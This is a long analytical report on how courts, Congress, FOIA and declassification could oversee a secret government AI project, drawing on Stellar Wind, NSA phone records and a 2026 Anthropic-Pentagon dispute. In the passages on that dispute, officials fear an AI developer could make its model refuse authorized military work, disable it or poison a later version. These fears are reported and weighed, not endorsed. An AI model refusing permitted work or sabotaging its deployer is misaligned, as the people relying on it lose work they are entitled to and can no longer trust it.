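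The administration then moved the rest of the program under court orders. In early 2007 one judge approved a legal theory for intercepting the content of messages, but a second judge soon rejected it, so the administration asked Congress for a new law. Congress passed a temporary one that August and the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008. Section 702, which the 2008 act added to the 1978 law, lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The court approves the rules each year but not the individual targets. The inspectors general noted that the 2008 act gave the government even broader power over international communications than the program Bush had acknowledged.

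Congress therefore endorsed much of what it had not known about, and the program's defenders can reasonably cite that as support. But the lawmakers briefed in 2001 could not hold hearings, amend a bill, set an expiry date or order a review by the inspectors general, as lawmakers could in 2008.

### The phone records nobody could discuss

The bulk collection of phone records got no such debate. In May 2006 the surveillance court began ordering phone companies to give the NSA daily records of nearly all their customers' calls. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Officials persuaded the court that all the records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need. The statute was public, but ordinary readers would not have guessed that the court read it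 this way. The court did not write a full opinion explaining its interpretation until August 2013.

Judges could now refuse to authorize the surveillance, but they depended on the NSA for information about it. In early 2009 they learned that the agency had been breaking the court's rules since the orders began. It was checking incoming records against about 17,800 phone numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the court's standard. The NSA told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

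Some members of Congress knew about the surveillance but could not disclose it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Congress renewed the law that week. The Justice Department had prepared a classified summary for all members, but the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House, which included dozens of newcomers. When Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in March 2013 whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans, Clapper said no, "not wittingly".

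Three months later the Guardian published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. That December the government declassified the existence of the wider surveillance under Bush, according to The Black Vault's *Department of Justice Collection Activities Authorized by President George W. Bush*. In June 2015 Congress banned bulk collection under Section 215, told the government to release the surveillance court's significant opinions where possible, and let the court hear from independent lawyers.

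The table applies the four requirements for oversight to both periods.

| Overseer | What failed under Stellar Wind, 2001–2005 | What failed with the phone records, 2006–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Knowing: apart from the FBI, three officials knew for the first year and a half | Nothing formal; its lawyers argued for the program |
| NSA's lawyers and inspector general | Seeing: they could not read the legal opinion | Understanding: no one person grasped the whole system |
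| Surveillance court | Knowing, for every judge but one; acting, for that one | Seeing: for almost three years it had a false account |
| Congress | Knowing, for most members; understanding and acting, for those briefed | Seeing, for many members; acting, for those who objected |
| Press and public | Knowing | Knowing |

Congress and the court both knew more in the second period, but neither stopped the collection until the public found out. Judges could at least impose rules and tighten them when the NSA broke them. But Wyden needed the votes of colleagues who either had not read about the program or did not share his alarm, and he could not appeal directly to voters.

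### Was it worth it, and did it have to be so secret?

Inspectors general found it hard to measure the program's value. The FBI surveyed the leads it received from the NSA and judged 1.2 percent of them significant, meaning they helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant. A second survey found no significant leads. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that the program had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Agents also investigated many people in the United States who turned out to have no link to terrorism, and the FBI kept their names, addresses and other personal details.

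Hayden and Mueller objected to judging the program by its percentage of hits. Mueller said the FBI had to follow every lead, which is a fair point, since one prevented attack could justify thousands of dead ends. Hayden said the program would almost certainly have found two of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid Almihdhar and Nawaf Alhazmi, had it existed earlier. But the CIA had identified both men as suspected terrorists well before the attacks and had been slow to tell the FBI, so they are a poor example of what better wiretaps would have fixed. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, said it had found no case in which the phone records program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

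Secrecy made the program less useful. The White House and agency heads cleared too many senior CIA managers and too few of the CIA analysts who could have used the information. A small team at FBI headquarters rewrote the NSA's reports at a lower classification for the field offices to protect the NSA as the source, so agents there got phone numbers with little explanation of why they mattered. The Blaze highlighted the finding that the program would have been more useful if more agents and analysts had known of it.

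The need after September 11 was urgent, and it is hard to blame Bush for acting first and explaining later in the first few weeks. Hayden was also careful about limits. The first order's wording could have allowed the NSA to record calls between two people inside the United States, but he told Addington that the agency would not do it. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse.

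Urgency is a much weaker excuse for the following years. Congress showed it could act quickly when it amended the 1978 law in the Patriot Act in October 2001, less than seven weeks after the attacks. That September, the House intelligence committee had asked the NSA to help draft an amendment letting the president order surveillance without court approval. The NSA's general counsel sent the idea to Gonzales, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General found no record of a reply. Anecdotal evidence suggested that officials feared a public debate would reveal intelligence methods.

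That fear might justify telling few outsiders, but it does not explain keeping the program from government lawyers with top clearances. The NSA cleared about 90 of its own staff in the first week, while the White House gave access to three Justice Department officials outside the FBI in a year and a half. The department's inspector general doubted that clearing a few more lawyers would have endangered national security. He thought the secrecy made careful legal review more necessary, because nobody outside could catch a mistake.

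### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 has had an expiry date since Congress created it, and it lapsed in mid-June 2026. Some members of both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans' communications. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), written for EFF, reports that in April they held out overnight and forced leaders to settle for a ten-day extension. Congress then postponed the deadline again, and in June *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) argued that lawmakers should renew the power only with a warrant rule. A last attempt at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, according to *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (ABC News, 2026).

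How much surveillance ended when Section 702 lapsed is less clear. In the past, collection that the court had already approved could continue until the approval ran out, and CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) described a dispute over what the lapse meant. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, were pushing in November for renewal before the new Congress took office. Baratta (2026) wrote in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, and that the incoming Democratic majority would probably have insisted on reforms. Both articles are hostile to the plan.

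Critics of Section 702 had leverage because the power would end unless a majority in Congress voted to keep it. Stellar Wind had to be renewed far more often, but the president renewed it himself.

### What an AI project would share with Stellar Wind

A secret AI project would probably leave out the same people. Officials treat the staff who check a program as optional, unlike the staff who build it, so the project might clear a thousand engineers and only a handful of lawyers and safety testers. Those lawyers could easily repeat Yoo's mistake of approving an inaccurate description. If nobody at the NSA fully understood a database of phone records, officials will find it harder to tell a lawyer exactly what a frontier model does with the data it receives.

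An AI project would also have plenty of scary memos. Intelligence reports that China was about to overtake the United States, some of them true, could justify renewing an emergency power again and again for years. Officials could also rely on a secret reading of a public law such as the Defense Production Act, which is broad enough to make that tempting.

Stellar Wind was much easier to hide than a large AI project would be, since it started with only 50 new servers and the existing phone network. With AI, legislators would be more likely to know about the project but not see enough of it or not understand it, as happened with the phone records.

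The other difference is that overseers of an AI project could have less law to rely on. Baker, Comey and Goldsmith could object because the 1978 law forbade most of what the NSA was doing, and because the program's results kept turning up in applications to a court. The same law would apply to a project that used AI to search Americans' messages. But no comparable statute governs how the government must test its own AI model, or when it must stop training one. A lawyer in Goldsmith's position might think such a project reckless and still have no legal ground for refusing to sign.

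## Could courts review a secret AI project?

Suppose a journalist who covers AI companies suspects that the government is using a secret model to read her messages. Border officers keep pulling her aside, and one asks about a source she has named only in a private email. If she sued and won, a judge could order the government to stop, even over the president's objection. To win, she would have to prove that the project had affected her, avoid dismissal when the government said the evidence was secret, and persuade a judge to question officials' view of the danger.

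### Proving that the project affected her

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, meaning they have suffered or are about to suffer a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Believing that the government is breaking the law is not enough. The journalist could sue for records under FOIA without proving any harm, but if she won, she would get only documents.

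The Supreme Court made standing very hard to prove against secret programs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged Section 702 on the day it became law in 2008. They regularly talked to foreigners whom the NSA was likely to target, and some had started flying abroad to talk in person. The Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and listed five things that would have to happen first, including that the NSA would target the plaintiffs' own contacts, use this law instead of another, and pick up conversations in which the plaintiffs took part. The travel costs did not count, because people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they can't prove. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception was as likely as most future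 events that courts accept.

The plaintiffs could not have offered much better evidence, since the list of targets was secret. Alito reasoned that someone else could still bring the case, because prosecutors had to notify any defendant against whom they used evidence from the program. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that defendants would get this notice, but prosecutors had never sent one. When the lawyer found out, he pressed the Justice Department to change its practice, and it sent the first notice that October.

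A leak can give plaintiffs the proof they lack. The court order that Snowden leaked in 2013 was addressed to a Verizon subsidiary whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union. In 2015 an appeals court in New York let the group sue over the phone records program and ruled that the Patriot Act did not authorize it.

A plaintiff may not be allowed to use a secret document even after reading it. In 2004 Treasury officials accidentally gave the lawyers for an Islamic charity in Oregon a classified document that reportedly showed the NSA had listened to their calls. An appeals court ruled that they could not use the document, or even their memory of it. They rebuilt the case from public statements and won in 2010, then lost on appeal in 2012 because Congress had not allowed people to sue the government for that kind of damages.

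The journalist in the example would probably need a leak, a criminal charge or an official's mistake to show that anyone had used the project on her. Knowing that it existed would not be enough. The border officer's question is suspicious, but he could have heard about the source from someone else.

### The widows and the accident report

If a plaintiff did establish standing, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, its right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

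On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the thirteen people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that the plane had been on a highly secret mission and that releasing the report would hamper national security and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge offered to read the report privately and decide whether it contained any secrets. When the government refused, he ruled for the widows and awarded them $225,000.

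The Supreme Court reversed his decision by six votes to three without reading the report. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, but should not automatically insist on seeing it. The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim, but no amount of need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. Vinson thought the widows' need was fairly weak because the government had offered to let the surviving crew members testify. The widows settled for $170,000.

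Around 2000 Judith Loether, whose father was one of the engineers, found that the Air Force had declassified the report, and she bought a copy through a website. The report did not describe the secret equipment. The investigators had concluded that the plane was unsafe to fly because the Air Force had not installed heat shields it had ordered to prevent engine fires. They also found that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape.

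The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the justices. In 2005 an appeals court refused, accepting that officials in the early Cold War could reasonably have feared that even seemingly harmless details about a B-29 and its mission would help the Soviet Union. That may be what officials believed, but the report was also highly embarrassing to the Air Force, and the trial judge could have quickly separated the details of the mission from those about the missing heat shields.

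An AI project would have similar documents. A report on why a model misbehaved might describe both a secret capability and a test that managers had skipped. If officials claimed privilege over the whole report, a judge who followed Vinson's approach might never learn about the skipped test.

### When the privilege ends the whole case

In *Reynolds* the privilege kept one document out of the case, and the widows could have continued their suit without it. Later judges have used the privilege to dismiss entire lawsuits. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men said the CIA had flown them to countries where interrogators tortured them, and they sued a Boeing subsidiary that allegedly planned the flights. An appeals court in California dismissed the case by six votes to five. The majority thought a trial would risk exposing secrets even if the men could prove their claims from public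 evidence. They suggested that Congress or the executive branch could compensate the men instead.

Former workers at Area 51, a secret Air Force base in Nevada, also failed in court. In the 1990s they sued over toxic waste that they said crews had burned in open pits. The government would not confirm the base's name. President Clinton exempted the base from disclosing classified information under the pollution laws, and in 1998 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the workers' claims. Courts might also dismiss claims by technicians who fell ill at a secret data center.

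The Supreme Court strengthened the state secrets privilege twice in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret prison. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison was in Poland, but the justices ruled that the government could still refuse to confirm it. They reasoned that if insiders confirmed the location, they could damage foreign agencies' trust in the CIA in a way that news reports could not. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the government mainly wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

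The next day, in *FBI v. Fazaga*, the Court considered a rule in the 1978 surveillance law that lets judges privately examine surveillance records to decide whether the surveillance was legal. Muslims in California who said an FBI informant had spied on their mosques argued that Congress had meant this rule to replace the privilege, but the justices unanimously disagreed.

Some claims of privilege are clearly justified. If a project's model had broken into a Chinese weapons laboratory, the laboratory could use testimony about how the model got in to fix its security. But officials make the claim in the same form whether they are protecting an operation or hiding a mistake, so a court cannot tell from the form alone whether the claim is justified.

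### What judges can do with secret evidence

Judges can inspect documents privately, and sometimes that is enough to uncover an error. In January 2005 police handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco's airport because her name was on the no-fly list. She sued, and it took her about eight years to get a trial. In 2013 the attorney general invoked the state secrets privilege over some of the evidence, but Judge William Alsup still held the trial, closing parts of it to the public. He found that an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form.

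The journalist would need something similar if a model had wrongly flagged her, but an AI system's mistake would probably be harder to find than a wrongly ticked box. The judge might have to understand why the model gave the journalist a high score, which even its developers may not know.

Lawyers with security clearances could help courts review a secret AI project. In the Guantánamo cases, cleared lawyers read secret evidence at a secure site near Washington and could not discuss it with their clients. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge replace secret evidence with a summary. If the government will not provide what the defendant needs for a fair trial, the judge can dismiss the charge, so officials who insist on secrecy risk losing the case. In a civil suit over state secrets, secrecy usually harms the plaintiff instead. Members of Congress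 proposed rules for such suits in 2008, but Congress never passed them. The executive branch also maintains that it decides whether a plaintiff's lawyer needs to know a secret.

The surveillance court solves the problem of access, because its judges routinely read classified applications, but government lawyers usually appear before them unopposed. From 1979 to 2012 the court approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11. The judges were less passive than those figures suggest, since the presiding judge reported that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially during review. But judges can miss errors. The court had approved four FBI applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, before the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them in 2019.

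A court like this could review some uses of a secret AI model, such as searches of Americans' messages. It would be worse at judging whether a model was safe to deploy, because the project's staff would have chosen the tests and nobody at the hearing would have a reason to criticize those tests.

### A national security claim that did not survive questioning

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which kept the company off the military's classified networks, shows what judges can do when both sides have the evidence. The company's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses," and it refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced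 that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a "supply chain risk", using a law Congress passed to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March. On August 27 she ruled for the company on most of its claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Department rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but there wasn't one.

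Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The company answered in sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each model before using it. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to interfere. A week later he omitted that claim from another declaration. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's true concern, and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many other software suppliers could do the same.

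The judge accepted that courts owe officials deference on national security, but quoted the Supreme Court's view that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". In her view, officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them publicly, given it no chance to respond, and applied the law too broadly. She noted that Michael had emailed the company the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also found that Hegseth's notices to congressional committees left out a required discussion of milder alternatives. The department could still buy its AI from another company.

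Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to such exclusions go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which was much more deferential. In April its judges refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. They contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

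On September 25 the same two judges ruled for the government, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under the statute (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In his view, officials "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

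Katsas has a point, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, testers can't try every situation, and a military should not have to wait for sabotage before changing suppliers. But he asked only whether officials' fear was reasonable, while Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would do what they feared. A company can hardly disprove a prediction about its future conduct, so officials will win most cases if judges take Katsas's approach. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticized the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

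Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. The September ruling did not overturn Lin's decision, which rested on a different law.

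### Would a classified project give anyone the same chance?

Anthropic could easily show that it had been harmed, because Trump had named it in public and it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Trump and Hegseth also announced their decisions on social media, in language so hostile that Lin used it as evidence of their motive. Officials running a secret project would have no reason to announce whom they were targeting, or why.

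When officials act privately, even a large company is much less likely to get into court in time. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the Commerce Department's unpublished June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The department lifted the order 18 days later, and courts rarely finish reviewing a government decision that quickly.

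The evidence in Lin's case was also public. The government filed the whole record on the docket, although Anthropic learned the stated reasons for its designation only after it sued. If officials had classified Michael's memo, Lin might have read it alone, without an Anthropic engineer to explain that the company could not switch off a model it had already delivered. She would have had little reason to doubt a senior official's sworn warning about danger to troops.

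Some people inside a classified project could bring claims, but the claims would be weak. An engineer who lost her clearance after reporting a safety problem could identify a specific harm. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and judges have generally stayed out of such decisions since. She might still argue that officials had violated her constitutional rights. A contractor's suit could be blocked under *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a case over a canceled stealth aircraft. The Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from deciding a contract dispute, it should generally leave both sides where they were when they sued.

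Courts would probably be most useful at the start, if the government tried to take over private laboratories. When President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, the companies went to a judge that same night and won in the Supreme Court less than two months later. AI companies could do the same if a president claimed their laboratories under the Defense Production Act, since they would have an obvious injury, a public order and a statute to argue about. But they might prefer to negotiate. Once they had accepted the government's terms and their staff had signed secrecy agreements, the next person with a complaint might be someone like the journalist, whose only evidence was a border officer's odd question.

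## What could the public obtain through freedom of information and declassification?

A journalist who can't prove that a model read her email could still request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Anyone can request a federal agency's records without giving a reason, and can sue if the agency refuses. But the law has nine exemptions, and at least four of them would readily apply to a government AI project's records.

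### How a request runs

A requester writes to the agency that probably holds the records and describes them closely enough for staff to find them. The agency has 20 working days to decide what it will release. In urgent cases, the requester can ask for expedited processing, and the agency must rule on that within ten calendar days. After a refusal, the requester normally appeals within the agency and then sues in federal court, where the agency has to justify what it withheld. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

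Agencies often miss these deadlines. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall, who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, calls the law broken. Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, and the backlog also reached a record. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

The Freedom of Information Act covers agencies, including some White House offices but not the president's closest staff, so it doesn't reach everyone who might run an AI project. The Office of the National Cyber Director accepts requests but does not process them for the White House Office, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page. In 1996 an appeals court ruled that the National Security Council was not an agency under the act either. If a president ran the project through the council's staff, the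 public could not request its papers until five years after that president left office, and officials could still withhold whatever remained classified.

The public mostly cannot obtain companies' own files either. A requester could in principle ask a government laboratory for its training logs, but logs that a contractor keeps for itself are usually not agency records.

FOIA also gives access only to existing records and does not require officials to answer questions. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they keep no record of their exchanges with AI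 systems. If an official asked a model which journalists to watch and saved no record of the exchange, the public could not obtain it through FOIA.

People are already using FOIA to ask about military and intelligence uses of AI. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) sought records of how the NSA uses AI and how that affects Americans' civil liberties. The War Horse, a nonprofit news organization, sued in September 2026 over the Pentagon's refusal to disclose how senior officials use AI tools, according to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

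### The exemptions an AI project would invoke

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether a classified record had been properly classified. Congress changed that the next year, over President Ford's veto, so judges can now read the records privately and decide for themselves. But Congress also expected courts to give substantial weight to agencies' sworn statements, and judges generally accept any explanation of harm that seems logical or plausible.

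Judges rarely reject a claim under Exemption 1, and higher courts don't always back them when they do. In 2012 a judge in Washington ordered trade officials to release a short classified paper about their position in negotiations that had ended years earlier. An appeals court reversed the order in 2013, deferring to the officials' prediction that release would make future negotiations harder. Courts would probably be even more cautious about a report describing which networks an AI model can break into.

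Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and the Department of Justice keeps a list of the statutes that courts have accepted. Some are very broad. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about any of its activities, including how many people it employs, without showing that release would do harm. The Pentagon can similarly withhold technical data that has military uses and is subject to export controls. An NSA project could therefore lose its claim to Exemption 1 and still withhold its records. Congress has also excused the CIA and the NSA from searching certain operational files.

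Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government gets from outside. Agencies once had to show that release would probably cause competitive harm. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, they have roughly had to show only that the company customarily keeps the information private. The exemption would cover a contractor's training recipe, and perhaps the safety results the contractor gave to the Commerce Department's testers. A government laboratory could not use the exemption to withhold its own research, but classification would usually keep that research secret.

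Exemption 5 covers internal documents that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice, communications with the president, and staff recommendations made before a decision. Agencies can't use the protection for staff recommendations to hide the rules they actually apply, which courts call "working law". Unlike the others, that protection also ends after 25 years.

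Sometimes an agency will not say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, it refused to confirm or deny that it had any. Courts have allowed this response ever since, if confirming that records exist would reveal something exempt from disclosure. An agency would naturally respond this way to questions about a closely guarded secret, and the requester would have very little basis for a challenge.

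An agency can lose the right to neither confirm nor deny that it has records if officials discuss the subject publicly. In 2013 an appeals court ruled that the CIA could not refuse to say whether it had records on drone strikes after President Obama and other officials had publicly discussed the strikes. But judges apply this rule narrowly. In 2017 President Trump tweeted about ending payments to Syrian rebels, and *The New York Times* asked the CIA for records of the program. In 2020 an appeals court let the CIA neither confirm nor deny that it had any. If a president spoke publicly about a secret AI model, the public would not necessarily gain a right to records about it.

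### Asking for the White House framework

Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the secret AI framework shows how these exemptions work in practice. On August 7, 2026, four days after officials confirmed that the framework was finished, the group wrote to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that had ordered Anthropic to cut off its models in June. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority, as well as the same kinds of records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July to coordinate repairs of software flaws that AI helps to find.

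ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite the request, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to resend its letter by another route. On September 1 the group sued all four and asked the judge to make them finish by the end of the month.

The group argued that the records would be out of date within weeks, because companies release new models every few weeks or months and each one may go through the review. Several people outside the group supported the motion. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said legislators were about to vote on AI standards without being allowed to read the federal ones. Arthur Rothrock, who runs a legal software company that had lost access to Anthropic's models in June, said a reported 100 or so organizations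 were getting new models early and he could not find out whether his competitors were among them (Protect Democracy's memorandum quotes both).

The science office quickly sent a first release of 132 pages, by mid-September, but nearly all the substance was blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of the pages. Marcus learned little more from them than that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

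On September 15 the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms given to companies in GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming the "trusted partners" who get models early, and the legal authority for both programs. On October 30 ONCD answered for all four defendants that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. The table is based on the account in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) of the government's Vaughn index, which lists the withheld records and the reasons for withholding them.

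| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (other statute), 5 (internal) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026, with discussion of legal authorities | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (commercial) |

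The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The group had started by asking for a policy and was now arguing about a list of blank pages. The government may not have broken the agreement, though, because an agreement about what to search for and when to respond doesn't normally stop an agency from claiming exemptions.

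The most surprising claim is that the framework is classified. In August a White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would broadcast them. The group argued that the framework "appears to be unclassified" because of that remark and because officials had shown the text to companies. Trump's executive order also called for a classified process only for the benchmarks. The group said in its complaint that it wasn't seeking anything classified.

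The official who called the framework unclassified may have been wrong, or may have meant that most of it was unclassified. A few lines might refer to the secret thresholds, but the government would then have to explain why it couldn't black out those lines and release the rest. Or officials may have classified the text later. Current rules let an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time, with a very senior official taking part personally or directing the decision. A judge could reasonably ask who classified the framework and when.

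The government's letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase matches none of the three official classification levels. The nearest is Top Secret, which requires "exceptionally grave" damage. The wording may only be careless, but the level matters because, if the text was already classified in August, anyone who received it then should have had the right clearance.

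The other claims look weaker. For Exemption 3 the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. The framework sets out how officials review models, so most of it should fall outside that law. The claim of internal deliberation is hard to reconcile with a finished policy that officials had discussed with companies. In 2013 a judge ordered the Obama administration to release an unclassified directive on foreign development that it had circulated widely within the government. She rejected the administration's claim of presidential privilege and warned against "secret law". Protect Democracy could cite that ruling, but would also need to defeat the classification claim.

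The government's strongest argument may be for withholding the names of the trusted partners, both to keep those names from foreign spies and because it derived them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. But the government itself decided which partners to clear. It is also odd that officials called the messages classified, since most were emails to companies and officials can't lawfully send classified information over ordinary email.

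The only record the government cited for the legal authority behind the two programs was the draft executive order, dated nine days before Trump signed the final version. The search may have missed a fuller legal analysis, or the administration may simply rely on the president's general powers. The index listed no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims by November 6. Protect Democracy can ask the judge to read the seven pages privately, which would not take long. If the judge accepts the classification claim without reading them, the group probably won't obtain the framework, even if the other grounds for withholding it are weak.

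The refusal revealed the framework's title, date and length, and that officials were clearing partners for early access between late June and mid-September. Requesters get this kind of detail because of *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 ruling in which a court recognized that nobody can contest the withholding of a document without at least a description of it. If the government had been allowed to neither confirm nor deny that the records existed, these details would have stayed hidden.

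### Waiting for declassification

Classified records can also become public when their classification expires. Under Obama's order, classified records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. An evaluation report classified in 2026 would reach that point on December 31, 2051.

Agencies can get exceptions to automatic declassification for nine kinds of information, including anything that would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, weaken American codes, or reveal state-of-the-art technology in a weapon system. The weapon-system exception would cover a good deal of military AI. Agencies can keep some exempted information secret for 50 years and, in rare cases, 75 or more. Information can also lose its protection earlier, on a date an official set at the start. But agencies don't always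 publish what they declassify, and a document may stay in storage until someone asks for it.

President Bush signed the first Stellar Wind order in October 2001, so it is due for automatic declassification after 25 years, on December 31, 2026, unless officials have claimed an exception. Leaks, lawsuits and the inspectors general have already revealed most of what the program did.

Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document for early declassification, a process called mandatory declassification review. The agency has a year to decide. A requester who loses an internal appeal can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the National Security Council staff. The process doesn't cover information that originated with the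 sitting president or the White House staff, so it would not help with a project run from the White House.

The panel often disagrees with agencies. In its first two decades, it released at least some additional information from about three quarters of the documents it ruled on. Requesters choose which cases to appeal, so this figure doesn't show how often agencies are wrong overall, but it does show that a second set of officials with the same clearances frequently sees less danger in releasing information. Appeals move slowly, though. The panel has had more than 1,000 pending in recent years, and in the 2010s it usually decided a few dozen a year. At 50 a year, it would need 20 years to clear 1,000.

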